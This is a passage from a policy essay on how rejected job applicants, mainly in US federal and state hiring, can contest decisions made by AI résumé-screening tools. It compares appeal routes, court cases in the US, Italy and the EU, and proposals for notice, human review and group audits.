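Dana also has to connect the scorer to OPM. In the Federal Circuit's *Dowd v. Office of Personnel Management*, the Army alone had rated the applicant ineligible, so the Board could not hear the case. Later decisions accept less direct involvement by OPM, and an agency's use of an OPM qualification standard may be enough. The appeal is strongest where OPM assesses applicants itself, as it does for the Tech Force. If the agency bought and ran its own scorer, Dana may have no right to argue before any outside body that the tool fails the job-analysis rule, though an existing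 employee scored by the same tool could file a grievance.

### The appeals that OPM took over

In August 2026 OPM issued rules replacing the Board as the judge of appeals over layoffs, dismissals during probation, and suitability actions (OPM, 2026). Only suitability actions concern applicants. These are decisions that a person's character or conduct makes them unfit for federal employment, for example because they lied in an examination. Rejecting an applicant for a low AI score is not a suitability action. But the new procedure would apply if an agency decided that Dana had used AI despite certifying otherwise, and barred Dana from federal jobs for dishonesty.

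Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Right to appeal* (2026), Dana would have 30 days from the date of the final notice to appeal, or 40 if the notice came by post. The agency would have to hand over its complete record, with limited exceptions, and prove its charge on the balance of the evidence. Dana could regain eligibility and sometimes receive back pay, but could not take the decision to court. OPM's *Suitability Action Appeals* (2026) applies to appeals filed on or after 2 September.

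Previously, an administrative judge at the Board heard these cases (Government Executive, 2026). The American Federation of Government Employees argues in a court filing that OPM is shielding its own decisions from independent review (AFGE, 2026). OPM responds that its adjudicators will have had no part in the decision under appeal, and that only 55.8% of the Board's cases in the 2025 financial year finished within 120 days. Speed does help someone waiting to start a job. But OPM's director can reopen an initial decision before it becomes final, which is hard to reconcile with a fully independent review.

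OPM's list does not include the employment-practices appeal, so that apparently stays with the Board. The right to this appeal is insecure because it depends on a regulation that OPM can rewrite. In March 2026, the Board deleted another appeal right from its rules after OPM withdrew the regulation behind it, according to PolicyRisk's *Federal Job Shifts Lose Appeal Options Under New Rules*. That change affected employees whom agencies move into jobs without civil service protection.

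### Veterans, discrimination and the Special Counsel

Congress set the veterans' procedure by statute, in sections 3330a to 3330c of title 5, so OPM cannot change it. If Dana were a veteran with preference, Dana would first have to file a complaint with the Secretary of Labor within 60 days of the violation. The department must investigate and can subpoena documents. If it hasn't settled the matter after 60 days, Dana can go to the Board, and if the Board hasn't ruled on the merits after another 120 days, to a federal district court. A veteran who complained on the day of rejection could therefore wait about six months before going to court.

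This route has the strongest remedies. An applicant who wins gets lost wages and legal fees, and the Board or court doubles the wages if the agency broke the law wilfully. It also covers some AI mistakes, because section 3311 entitles veterans with preference to credit for all experience material to the job, paid or unpaid. A summary that omitted Dana's three years could violate that right, but a low mark for them probably would not, because in *Miller v. FDIC* (2016) the Federal Circuit held that the Board checks whether the agency considered a veteran's experience and does not reweigh it.

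An applicant who alleges discrimination must first contact an agency counsellor within 45 days. The agency then investigates itself, and the complainant can ask for a hearing before an EEOC judge. A hearing is useful in a dispute over software because the judge can order the agency to produce evidence, which might include other applicants' scores.

That process is changing. In August the commission proposed abolishing class complaints and the right to a hearing (Wagner, 2026, *EEOC votes to propose new rule stripping feds of hearing rights*), and by 7 December it had approved a final rule (Heckman, 2026, *EEOC approves final rule overhauling federal employees’ path to file discrimination complaints*). The commission's chair objected that agencies must currently "accept and defend against all claims", including implausible ones. If the final rule follows the proposal, applicants will lose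 the cheapest way to get the group figures that an adverse-impact claim needs. They could still sue in federal court under Title VII.

An applicant can complain to the Office of Special Counsel for free, and the office can demand documents from the agency. Refusing an appointment in breach of a rule that implements the merit principles is a prohibited practice, and Dana could argue that using a scorer with no job analysis fits that description. The office chooses which cases to pursue, and it can drop a complaint if the applicant knew of the problem more than three years before filing. It can take an agency to the Board, but an applicant it turns down can usually bring a case there alone only for whistleblower retaliation.

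### Getting hold of the records

Dana needs evidence for almost all of these routes. The Freedom of Information Act gives agencies 20 working days to answer a request, which is 28 calendar days if there are no public holidays, though many take longer. If Dana asked on the day of the rejection and the agency answered on time, two days would remain before the deadline for an employment-practices appeal.

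US citizens and permanent residents can also use the Privacy Act to see records that an agency files under their names. But the Act lets agencies exempt testing material used solely to judge qualifications for federal jobs, if releasing it would compromise the fairness of the examination. This exemption makes sense for a multiple-choice test that the agency will reuse, but less sense for Dana's total score or the résumé lines that the model cited. An agency would have a better argument for withholding a breakdown of her score by element of the crediting plan, since applicants could learn which phrases earn points.

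The Freedom of Information Act exempts trade secrets and confidential commercial information from disclosure. In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), the Supreme Court held that a business doesn't have to show that disclosure would cause it substantial competitive harm for the exemption to apply. An agency can therefore probably withhold a vendor's prompt or test results if the vendor normally keeps them private and supplied them in confidence.

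### Why due process protects teachers in post and not applicants

The Constitution forbids government to take away liberty or property without due process, which usually means telling people the reasons and hearing their side. An applicant rarely has anything that counts as property. In the leading case, *Board of Regents v. Roth* (1972), a Wisconsin state university declined to rehire David Roth after his one-year teaching contract and gave no reason. The Supreme Court held that a job counts as property only if the person has a legitimate claim of entitlement to it, from a source such as a contract or statute, and that wanting or expecting the job is not enough.

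Dana has a weaker claim than Roth, who had at least held the post. Under the rule of many, a manager may choose anyone on the list, so even the top scorer isn't entitled to the job. The Court left open a claim to a hearing if the government damages someone's good name or bars them from other public employment. An accusation of cheating might justify a hearing, but an ordinary low score does not.

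Justice Thurgood Marshall argued in dissent that every applicant is entitled to a government job unless the government can give a reason for refusing. He thought this would be little burden, because an agency that acts reasonably already has its reasons. Software that writes a rationale for every file makes giving reasons even easier, but a model's explanation may omit factors that affected the score, as Karvonen and Marks found with race and sex.

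Teachers already employed in Houston had a legally protected interest in their jobs, which applicants lack. The school district rated them with EVAAS, a statistical system owned by SAS. It estimated each teacher's effect by comparing the growth in their pupils' test scores with that of pupils across Texas. The district had set a goal of removing 85% of the teachers it rated ineffective. SAS treated its source code as a trade secret, so teachers could not check their own scores, and even their expert, who had limited access, could not reproduce them.

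In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), federal magistrate judge Stephen Smith refused to dismiss the teachers' due process claim because their contracts gave them a protected interest in their jobs and the secrecy left them no meaningful way to find a mistake in their scores. He did not order SAS to publish its code. He reasoned that if a government's secret algorithm can't satisfy due process, the remedy is to end the policy and leave the trade secret alone.

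The district also would not rerun the analysis to correct one teacher's score, partly because of the expense and partly because the correction could change other teachers' scores. Correcting an applicant's rank can also affect others, since moving Dana up to twenty-fifth pushes someone else off the list.

The judge rejected the teachers' other constitutional arguments, including one that the scores were too inaccurate to use, because a policy only has to be loosely rational to survive that kind of challenge. The parties settled that October, before any trial could decide whether the scores were wrong, and the district agreed not to dismiss teachers based on scores they could not verify. The case is therefore good evidence that a public employee with job protection can resist an unverifiable rating, but it is of almost no help to someone seeking a first job.

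### State and local examinations

Many states and cities let outside applicants contest an examination, but they allow little time. The Los Angeles Community College District's *Rule 624* (2023) gives candidates five working days to appeal after they review their results. They must point to a procedural error, bias, unlawful discrimination, abuse of discretion or a broken rule. If staff find that a question was flawed, they correct every candidate's score. If the same rule applied to an AI scorer, a flaw would mean rescoring the whole pool, which software makes easy.

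Candidates elsewhere in the county face a similar standard. *Reviews, Protests, and Appeals*, from the county education office (LACOE), says that candidates can't appeal just because they disagree with a score and must prove that the procedure was flawed. A candidate can do that for a multiple-choice question by disputing the answer. It is far harder when a model has awarded 79 points and the candidate can't see what they were for.

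Courts usually defer to examiners, but not completely. In New York, a candidate has four months to bring an Article 78 proceeding, in which a judge decides whether the decision was arbitrary or unlawful. Under *Acosta v. Lang* (1963), candidates who dispute an answer key must show that their own answer is at least as good as the official one. New York's constitution requires civil service examinations to be competitive as far as practicable, and in *Fink v. Finegan* (1936) the state's highest court held that this requires standards objective enough for other qualified examiners to review. An AI score might meet that test if an official can trace it to a published plan, but a similarity score alone probably would not.

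### Australia's review of promotions

Australia has an independent reviewer for these disputes, but mainly for people who already work in the public service. Under the scheme that covered the Services Australia round, a permanent employee who missed out on a promotion at grade APS 6 or below could apply for a review within 14 days of the official notice. A committee could then choose a different candidate, as committees did for 11 of the Services Australia promotions. The scheme did not cover jobs given to people from outside the public service, because those were not promotions.

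The rules depend on when the agency advertised the job, and a new scheme applies to vacancies advertised after 1 April 2025. The Merit Protection Commissioner's *Review of selection exercises and promotion decisions* describes reviews in which the commissioner decides whether the selection exercise met the legal requirements of merit and may recommend improvements.

A review of the whole recruitment exercise is better suited to automated screening because it can examine whether each test measured anything the job needed. However, a finding against the exercise doesn't show that the person who complained should have got the job. External applicants who suspect discrimination can complain to the Australian Human Rights Commission, but they would have to show more than a badly designed test.

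### Italy's teacher-assignment algorithm

Italy's courts have gone furthest in saying what a public body must disclose about software that allocates jobs. After a school reform in 2015, the education ministry used an algorithm to assign tens of thousands of teachers to posts around the country. Teachers complained that it had sent them to distant provinces while colleagues with lower scores got posts nearer home, and that nobody could explain why.

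In judgment 2270 of April 2019 the Council of State, Italy's highest administrative court, accepted that automation suits a large, repetitive task like this one. But it treated the algorithm itself as an administrative rule, so the public must be able to learn who designed it, how it reaches decisions, what priorities it applies and which data it uses. If the ministry publishes a formula, it must also translate it into a rule that people can read. Judges must be able to check both the rule and its application, as they would with a human decision.

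In Judgment 8472, that December, the court drew three principles from European law: the rule must be knowable, a human being must be able to check and overrule the result, and the algorithm must not discriminate. The court also refused to let software companies rely on confidentiality, reasoning that a company that supplies tools to the state accepts its duties of openness. Smith gave the opposite answer in Houston, where the code stayed secret and the district had to stop relying on it.

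The Italian approach works well for an algorithm that allocates places by fixed priorities, since someone wrote those priorities down. It is harder to apply to a language model, which has no such written priorities to translate. A ministry could publish its crediting plan and prompt, but neither would show why a model gave one teacher's experience four points and another's eight.

**Substitute teachers.** Disputes resumed when the ministry began using software to fill yearly substitute posts from provincial rankings. Suppose the teacher ranked fortieth asks only for posts at one school, and none is free in the first round. The software treats the teacher as having given up, so if a post opens there later, it goes to someone ranked lower, perhaps sixtieth. Several labour courts have found this contrary to merit and awarded compensation, but others have sided with the ministry, which argued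 that the published rules allowed it. The software probably worked as its designers intended. Because the rule was simple enough to state, teachers could use the published lists to prove that someone ranked below them had the post.

### The right to an explanation in Europe

EU data protection law gives people a direct right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" when a decision counts as automated under Article 22. The EU's Court of Justice explained what this requires in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone company had refused someone a €10-a-month contract because Dun & Bradstreet's automated assessment rated them a poor credit risk. The person asked how the assessment worked, but Dun & Bradstreet's answers did not explain the result.

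The Court held that the explanation must cover the procedure and principles actually applied, so that the person can understand which of their data mattered and how. Neither a complex formula nor a description of every step of the calculation meets this standard. Telling the person how different data would have changed the result may be enough. A company that claims trade secrecy must give the disputed material to the regulator or court, which decides how much the person may see.

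For Dana, such an explanation might be that the score would have been 84 instead of 79 if the model had counted the three years of insurance work. Dana could check and contest that. In a ranking, the applicant would also need to know the score of the last person referred, because five more points would not have changed the result if the cutoff was 90.

This right does not apply where an official really does review each file, since the decision is then not automated. The applicant can still get a copy of their personal data, normally within a month. In *Nowak* (2017), a case about a trainee accountant in Ireland, the Court held that a candidate's written answers and the examiner's comments on them are personal data. The same reasoning should cover comments generated by a model. The EU AI Act adds a right to an explanation of a high-risk system's role in a decision, even if a person made the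 decision. But this right depends on the Act's high-risk rules, which the EU has moved to postpone.

Britain kept the right to information about automated decisions and, in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, requires employers to let people comment on such a decision, contest it and obtain human intervention. British judges may consider *Dun & Bradstreet* but need not follow it. UK law also gives candidates less access to their test records. The Data Protection Act 2018 exempts what candidates write in an examination from the right of access, and lets examiners delay giving out marks. Its definition of an examination is broad enough to include most online recruitment tests, so an applicant to the British civil service could learn their mark but not see their answers.

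People who have never worked for the government can take a complaint about merit to Britain's Civil Service Commission after raising it with the department, whereas promotion reviews under Australia's old scheme were closed to them. However, the commission can only recommend a remedy, so an applicant who proves that the selection broke the rules may still not get the job.

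## What would an effective right to contest a screening decision include?

Most of these routes let a rejected applicant complain without first learning what went wrong. In *The Right to Contest AI*, Kaminski and Urban (2021) argued that Americans need an individual right to contest AI decisions, modelled on due process. US proposals had focused on supervising whole systems, whereas EU law also let people dispute their own result.

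Kaminski and Urban classify rights to contest by their form and their scope. A right can consist of precise rules, such as a ten-day deadline, or a general standard, such as a fair chance to respond. It can cover procedure alone or also define when the person should win. A mixture of rules and standards seems best for civil service hiring. Applicants have little time and usually no lawyer, so precise rules should set the deadlines and specify who reviews the case. But nobody can list in advance every way of describing relevant experience, so the merits need a standard. Under the standard the merit principle already provides, the applicant should win if the evidence shows that they meet the criterion.

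*Beyond Explanation* (Stewart, 2026) lists five points where a challenge to an algorithmic decision can fail. The person may get no reason for the decision, get a reason but no evidence to test it, have nowhere to take the evidence, face a reviewer who has no clear criteria, or win and see nothing change. Stewart examined 168 legal disputes over algorithmic decisions in employment, housing, credit and other fields. In the disputes that had ended, 101 of the 109 challengers with access to evidence about the system succeeded, compared with one of the 11 without it.

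As Stewart acknowledges, these figures don't show that access causes success, because people with strong cases are more likely to reach court and to obtain evidence. One researcher coded all the cases. In borderline cases, Stewart counted people as having partial access if they could make specific, testable claims about the system, which also tends to put strong cases in that group.

### What there is to dispute

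Suppose a state agency hiring benefits caseworkers requires a year of experience managing individual cases. Robin has managed cases at a housing charity for eight years, but the job title on Robin's résumé is "service coordinator". Software marks the requirement as not met, and an official approves the rejection.

An explanation would tell Robin why this happened, but to change the result, Robin has to show that something was wrong with the facts, the criterion or the tool.

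If the software misread the dates and recorded eight months of work, Robin needs a correction of fact. The agency can fix the record and run the check again without affecting anyone else. If the agency accepts only people who have held the title "caseworker", Robin is disputing the criterion, because the job needs the experience and not the title. The agency would have to drop that rule for every applicant. The facts and the criterion may also both be right, but the software may not recognise casework under another name. This fault in the tool has probably affected other people in the same pool.

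Robin can't choose among these arguments without knowing what happened, so the content of the rejection notice matters a great deal.

With a bare rejection, Robin learns only that the application was unsuccessful. The reason could be a missing document, a test result or the experience requirement. Robin can write back claiming to be well qualified, but the letter may address the wrong point. As *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) puts it, someone told only that an opaque system rejected them "has nothing to challenge".

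**A score.** Robin learns that the application scored 62 and the cut score was 70. Robin can now at least argue that the software is too inconsistent for eight points to matter. When Privacy International submitted identical CVs for one job, the scores differed by as much as 1.73 points out of 10, proportionally more than twice Robin's gap. But Robin has no evidence that this agency's software varies as much, and the score doesn't show that Robin's casework earned no credit.

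An effective right to contest would include being told which criterion the applicant failed and which passage the agency relied on. Suppose Robin learns that the agency marked "one year managing individual cases" as not met, relying on the line "Service Coordinator, 2016–2024". Robin can reply that the next line of the résumé describes a caseload of 45 tenants, interviews to assess their eligibility and written decisions on emergency grants. A reviewer can check this in a few minutes and see which line the software overlooked.

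The case is harder if the résumé has no such line. Robin could send the charity's official description of the job, but the software didn't have that document and the other applicants may not have sent anything similar. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) argues that a decision should rest on all the available evidence, including facts that the software had no field for. A competition with a closing date needs a limit on late evidence. The agency could accept proof of anything the application had already claimed, but no experience that the applicant first mentions afterwards. Robin had listed the job, so the description would count. US federal applicants would have a particularly good case for such a rule because their résumés are limited to two pages.

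### Reasons to review and reasons to reverse

Robin might also learn that the same résumé would have scored 74 with the title "caseworker". Computer scientists call this a counterfactual explanation, because it describes how the result would change if one input were different. Software can generate such explanations without anyone examining the model's inner workings.

Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, distinguish evidence strong enough to start a review from evidence strong enough to overturn the decision. Robin's counterfactual should easily be enough to start a review, because the result went from fail to pass when the job title changed but the work did not.

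Reversing the decision isn't enough, for a reason Freiesleben and colleagues set out formally. Two descriptions of the same work received different scores, so at least one score must be wrong, but the wrong one could be the 74. The software may score anyone who uses the word "caseworker" too highly. To find out, a person has to mark Robin's experience against the plan.

Freiesleben and colleagues think other kinds of evidence can also justify reversal. One is wrong data, as when the software misreads Robin's dates. Another is disagreement among equally good models. Suppose the agency could have chosen any of ten scorers that performed equally well in testing, and three of them would have passed Robin. If Robin should pass, seven of the ten are wrong, and if Robin should fail, three are. A scorer picked at random therefore has at least a 30% chance of getting Robin's case wrong.

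That is a good reason to have a person review the file, but a weak reason to reverse the result, since most of the models still rejected Robin. An agency that reinstated every applicant whose rejection had a 30% chance of being a mistake would admit many unqualified people. The agency would do better to run several scorers from the start and send any application on which they disagree to an official.

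Applicants could also test the software themselves. Stewart proposes letting them submit changed versions of their application to see whether the result changes, without learning how the model works. One applicant to iTutorGroup, a tutoring company, exposed an age filter by reapplying with a later birth date. The company paid $365,000 in 2023 to settle the EEOC's case. A federal job applicant who did the same could face a ban for dishonesty, so the agency would have to provide an official way to run these tests.

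An effective right to contest would have to limit how many times applicants can test the model with changed traits, because someone who can query it without limit can learn to reproduce it. Applicants could easily use up a small allowance. Changing race and sex separately and then together takes three tests, and covering every combination of five traits takes 31, even with only one alternative for each. Applicants may also not know which traits to test. Huang and Grote discuss Kyle Behm, who has bipolar disorder and failed personality tests for low-skilled service jobs. He might not have realised that his condition was relevant to the result. Huang and Grote suggest giving applicants a case worker who knows the model and the law. That would probably cost too much for every rejection, but a union or a civil service commission could employ a few.

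### What the agency would have to provide

The first requirement is notice that software was used in the decision. Without it, Robin would probably assume that an official had read the résumé and found the experience too thin. In Britain, employers must tell applicants when they make automated decisions about them and explain how the tools work, according to the data protection regulator's guidance, *Here's what jobseekers need to know about automated recruitment decisions* (ICO, 2026). An agency should give this notice before people apply, so that a disabled applicant can ask for another format, and again with the rejection. It should give notice even when an official signs off the result, since an applicant can't tell how closely the official looked.

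When an agency rejects an applicant, it should give them the criterion they failed and the evidence for that finding. If the agency ranked people, the applicant also needs their points on each criterion and the lowest score among the applicants it referred. The software should record the application passages it relies on as it scores, because an explanation that a language model writes afterwards can leave out the real cause of the score.

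Applicants need access to the data behind a decision as well as the reason for it. Huang and Grote give the example of a bank that refuses a mortgage because its records overstate the applicant's debts. A counterfactual explanation could reveal the error only if it mentioned debt, whereas showing the applicant the record would always reveal it. Before scoring anyone, a hiring agency could show applicants the employers, dates and qualifications that its software extracted and ask them to correct any mistakes. This costs very little, and nobody would have to appeal the mistakes that applicants catch at this stage.

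The next requirement is a fresh assessment by a trained person who has not seen the score or the first official's decision. People tend to follow AI advice, so a reviewer who starts from "62, not met" is likely to look for reasons to confirm it. The agency could hide the outcome more thoroughly by mixing Robin's application with a few that passed, but this would take extra time.

The reviewer then needs the power to put Robin back in the competition before the agency fills the vacancy. Otherwise Robin may get only an apology and a promise of priority for a later job. If the agency shares its list with others, it must correct every copy.

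The agency can reduce disputes by relying less on any one result. The Merit Protection Commissioner advises Australian agencies to avoid rejecting candidates based on a single AI-assisted assessment, combine several tools, and involve people at different stages.

### Objections

**Test security.** An agency that reuses a test has good reason to keep the questions and answer key secret. That reason doesn't apply to the experience requirement that Robin failed, which the agency published in the advert. For a multiple-choice test, the agency could release the score for each skill and let an independent reviewer check the questions in private. It could keep the points for each element of a crediting plan secret until the list closes.

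Robin can contest the decision without the vendor's trade secrets, such as its code, prompt or training data. The criterion belongs to the agency, and the passage comes from Robin's own résumé. Secrecy is a bigger obstacle to proving that the tool is faulty in general, but a court or an independent expert could examine the model in confidence. If the vendor won't allow even that, the agency can't properly defend the tool either and should buy another.

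Robin will write "casework" next time, which does no harm because Robin has done casework and the new wording is more accurate. The danger is that people without the experience will game the screening by using the same word. But applicants can already copy phrases from the advert, as Privacy International's ChatGPT-written CVs did, and those CVs outscored the real ones. If a phrase is enough to raise someone's score, the main fault is in the scoring.

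Huang and Grote raise a related worry that already privileged people are better placed to exploit what they learn about a model. They are probably right, but keeping the criteria secret also favours privileged people, because they are more likely to know someone inside the agency or to pay for coaching. Sending every rejected applicant a notice narrows that advantage.

Contesting a decision would take two weeks if applicants have five working days to object and reviewers have another five to decide. Federal hiring already takes 87 days on average, so this would add about 16% if all other work stopped. But the agency could keep testing and interviewing the people who passed, let Robin catch up if the review succeeds, and wait only before making its final choice.

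**Fairness to other candidates.** If the list has a fixed length, restoring Robin may push someone else off, as restoring Dana would. That person held the place only because of a mistake, and if the agency finishes its reviews before it sends the list to the manager, it never has to tell them they were on it. An agency that refers everyone above a cut score avoids the problem because it can add Robin without removing anyone.

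The people who don't object have a stronger complaint. Suppose 12 other applicants described casework under different titles and accepted their rejections. It would be unfair to reinstate only Robin for being more persistent. When a review uncovers a fault in the tool, the agency should check the other rejections for the same fault and reassess the people affected. Lawfare's *Challenging the Machine*, on contesting government AI, argues that disputing one decision can uncover systemic errors and save money in the long run.

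**Staff time.** Suppose the agency rejects 3,500 applicants, 5% of them contest the result, and each review takes 30 minutes. The 175 reviews would take about 88 hours, or roughly three days for four people. Reading all 3,500 rejected applications for 10 minutes each would take 583 hours. The reviews would take that long only if a third of the rejected applicants contested the result.

The 5% is an assumption and could be too low. Objecting takes little effort when the notice is clear, and people can use a language model to write the objection. At 20%, the reviews would take 350 hours. But a clear reason will also persuade some people that the agency was right, so they won't object. The estimate leaves out the cost of setting up notices, training reviewers and reassessing other applicants when a review finds a wider fault. Freiesleben and colleagues reply to the cost objection that it is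 questionable whether a decision maker that can't afford to support challenges should automate the decision at all. That seems right for a public employer, because it saves money by not reading the applications, while the applicants are harmed by the resulting mistakes.

Human recruiters and screening software should both have to explain rejections. This also addresses critics' objection that the requirement holds software to a higher standard than recruiters, who seldom give reasons. A panel that rejected Robin for the wrong job title would have made the same mistake, and Robin would have needed the same information to correct it. Software makes it easier to record the reason for every application.

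### Patterns that no single review can show

Even a cheap and careful appeal system finds only some of the mistakes. If 8% of the 3,500 rejections were wrong, 280 people would have been wrongly rejected. If they objected at the same 5% rate as everyone else, the agency would correct 14 of the mistakes. If a quarter of them objected, it would correct 70 and miss 210. An agency therefore also has to re-mark a random sample of rejections, including those that nobody disputes.

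Adverse impact is even harder to contest, because appeals can fail to reveal it even if every rejected applicant appeals. In the earlier example, 30% of 600 applicants in group A pass and 20% of 400 in group B. If group B had passed at the same rate as group A, 40 more of its members would have passed. But the agency rejected 320 people from group B, and nothing in the files shows which 40 those would have been. A reviewer might read all 320 files, find that each applicant falls short of the plan and uphold every rejection. The plan itself could be producing the gap, perhaps by rewarding something the job doesn't need, but the reviewer's task is to apply it.

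Appeals might even widen the gap slightly. If 10% of rejected applicants in group A and 5% in group B objected, and half of the objections in each group succeeded, the agency would restore 21 people from group A and 8 from group B. The impact ratio would then fall from 0.67 to 0.66.

Conversely, Huang and Grote argue that a model may have similar results for two groups and still reject one person who would have passed with a different race. That person has a good individual complaint, but proving it doesn't show that the model disadvantages the group. A fair system therefore has to look for both problems.

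To make patterns visible, an agency would have to publish the number of people in each group who applied and passed at each step, as well as the impact ratio. It should also report how many people did not state their race or sex, and how often members of each group appealed and won. In small competitions these figures could identify individuals, so the agency would have to compare groups within each vacancy and then combine the results from several rounds. An independent auditor could examine the detailed records that the agency can't publish.

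*Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* describes software that could do some of this checking. One mode audits a batch of past decisions, reports adverse impact and lists the decisions that most need a second look. The other checks each decision as the screening tool makes it and sends suspicious rejections to a person before they become final. The second mode is more useful to applicants because it can act before the vacancy closes. But it flags rejections in which features linked to a protected trait lowered the score, so it could miss a gap between groups that arises from an apparently ordinary criterion. A US public employer would also have to give the same second look to applicants of every race.

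Applicants seem to value human review more than audits. In *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026) asked 1,919 American job seekers to choose between two imaginary hiring systems with randomly assigned features, eight times each. Offering human review after a rejection raised the chance that they chose a system by 15.6 percentage points, while an independent bias audit raised it by 6.8 points. Having a person make the final decision raised it by about 27 points, nearly the same effect as cutting wrongful rejections from 30% to 10%.

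Participants valued the appeal about equally whether the system made few mistakes or many. Wang and colleagues think people may value it partly for its own sake, as a sign of respect, though participants may also have doubted that it would work. The choices were hypothetical and the features cost nothing, so the results are weak evidence of how many people would actually appeal. The preference for personal remedies makes sense, since an audit gives Robin nothing to use. But an agency that offered only what applicants prefer would have no way to find the 40 missing people in group B.

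If an audit finds a gap and the agency can't justify it, the people affected need a way to bring a group claim. *Artificial Intelligence and Aggregate Litigation* (2026), a law review article, explains that screening software may make this easier because the group's members can point to a single cause when one tool replaces many separate recruiters. The article adds that group claims get harder when software treats each person differently. An agency that writes a new prompt and crediting plan for every vacancy may create this problem, because a fault in one vacancy's prompt doesn't prove a fault in another's. Lawmakers could reduce this problem by making the developer liable for faults that all its customers share.

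Group claims also remove the need to identify the 40, because the claimants would have to prove that the tool unlawfully deprived group B of about 40 places, but not which members would have filled them. A court could then order the agency to reassess all 320 with a better method, or divide the lost pay among them, giving each one-eighth of what a successful applicant would have earned.
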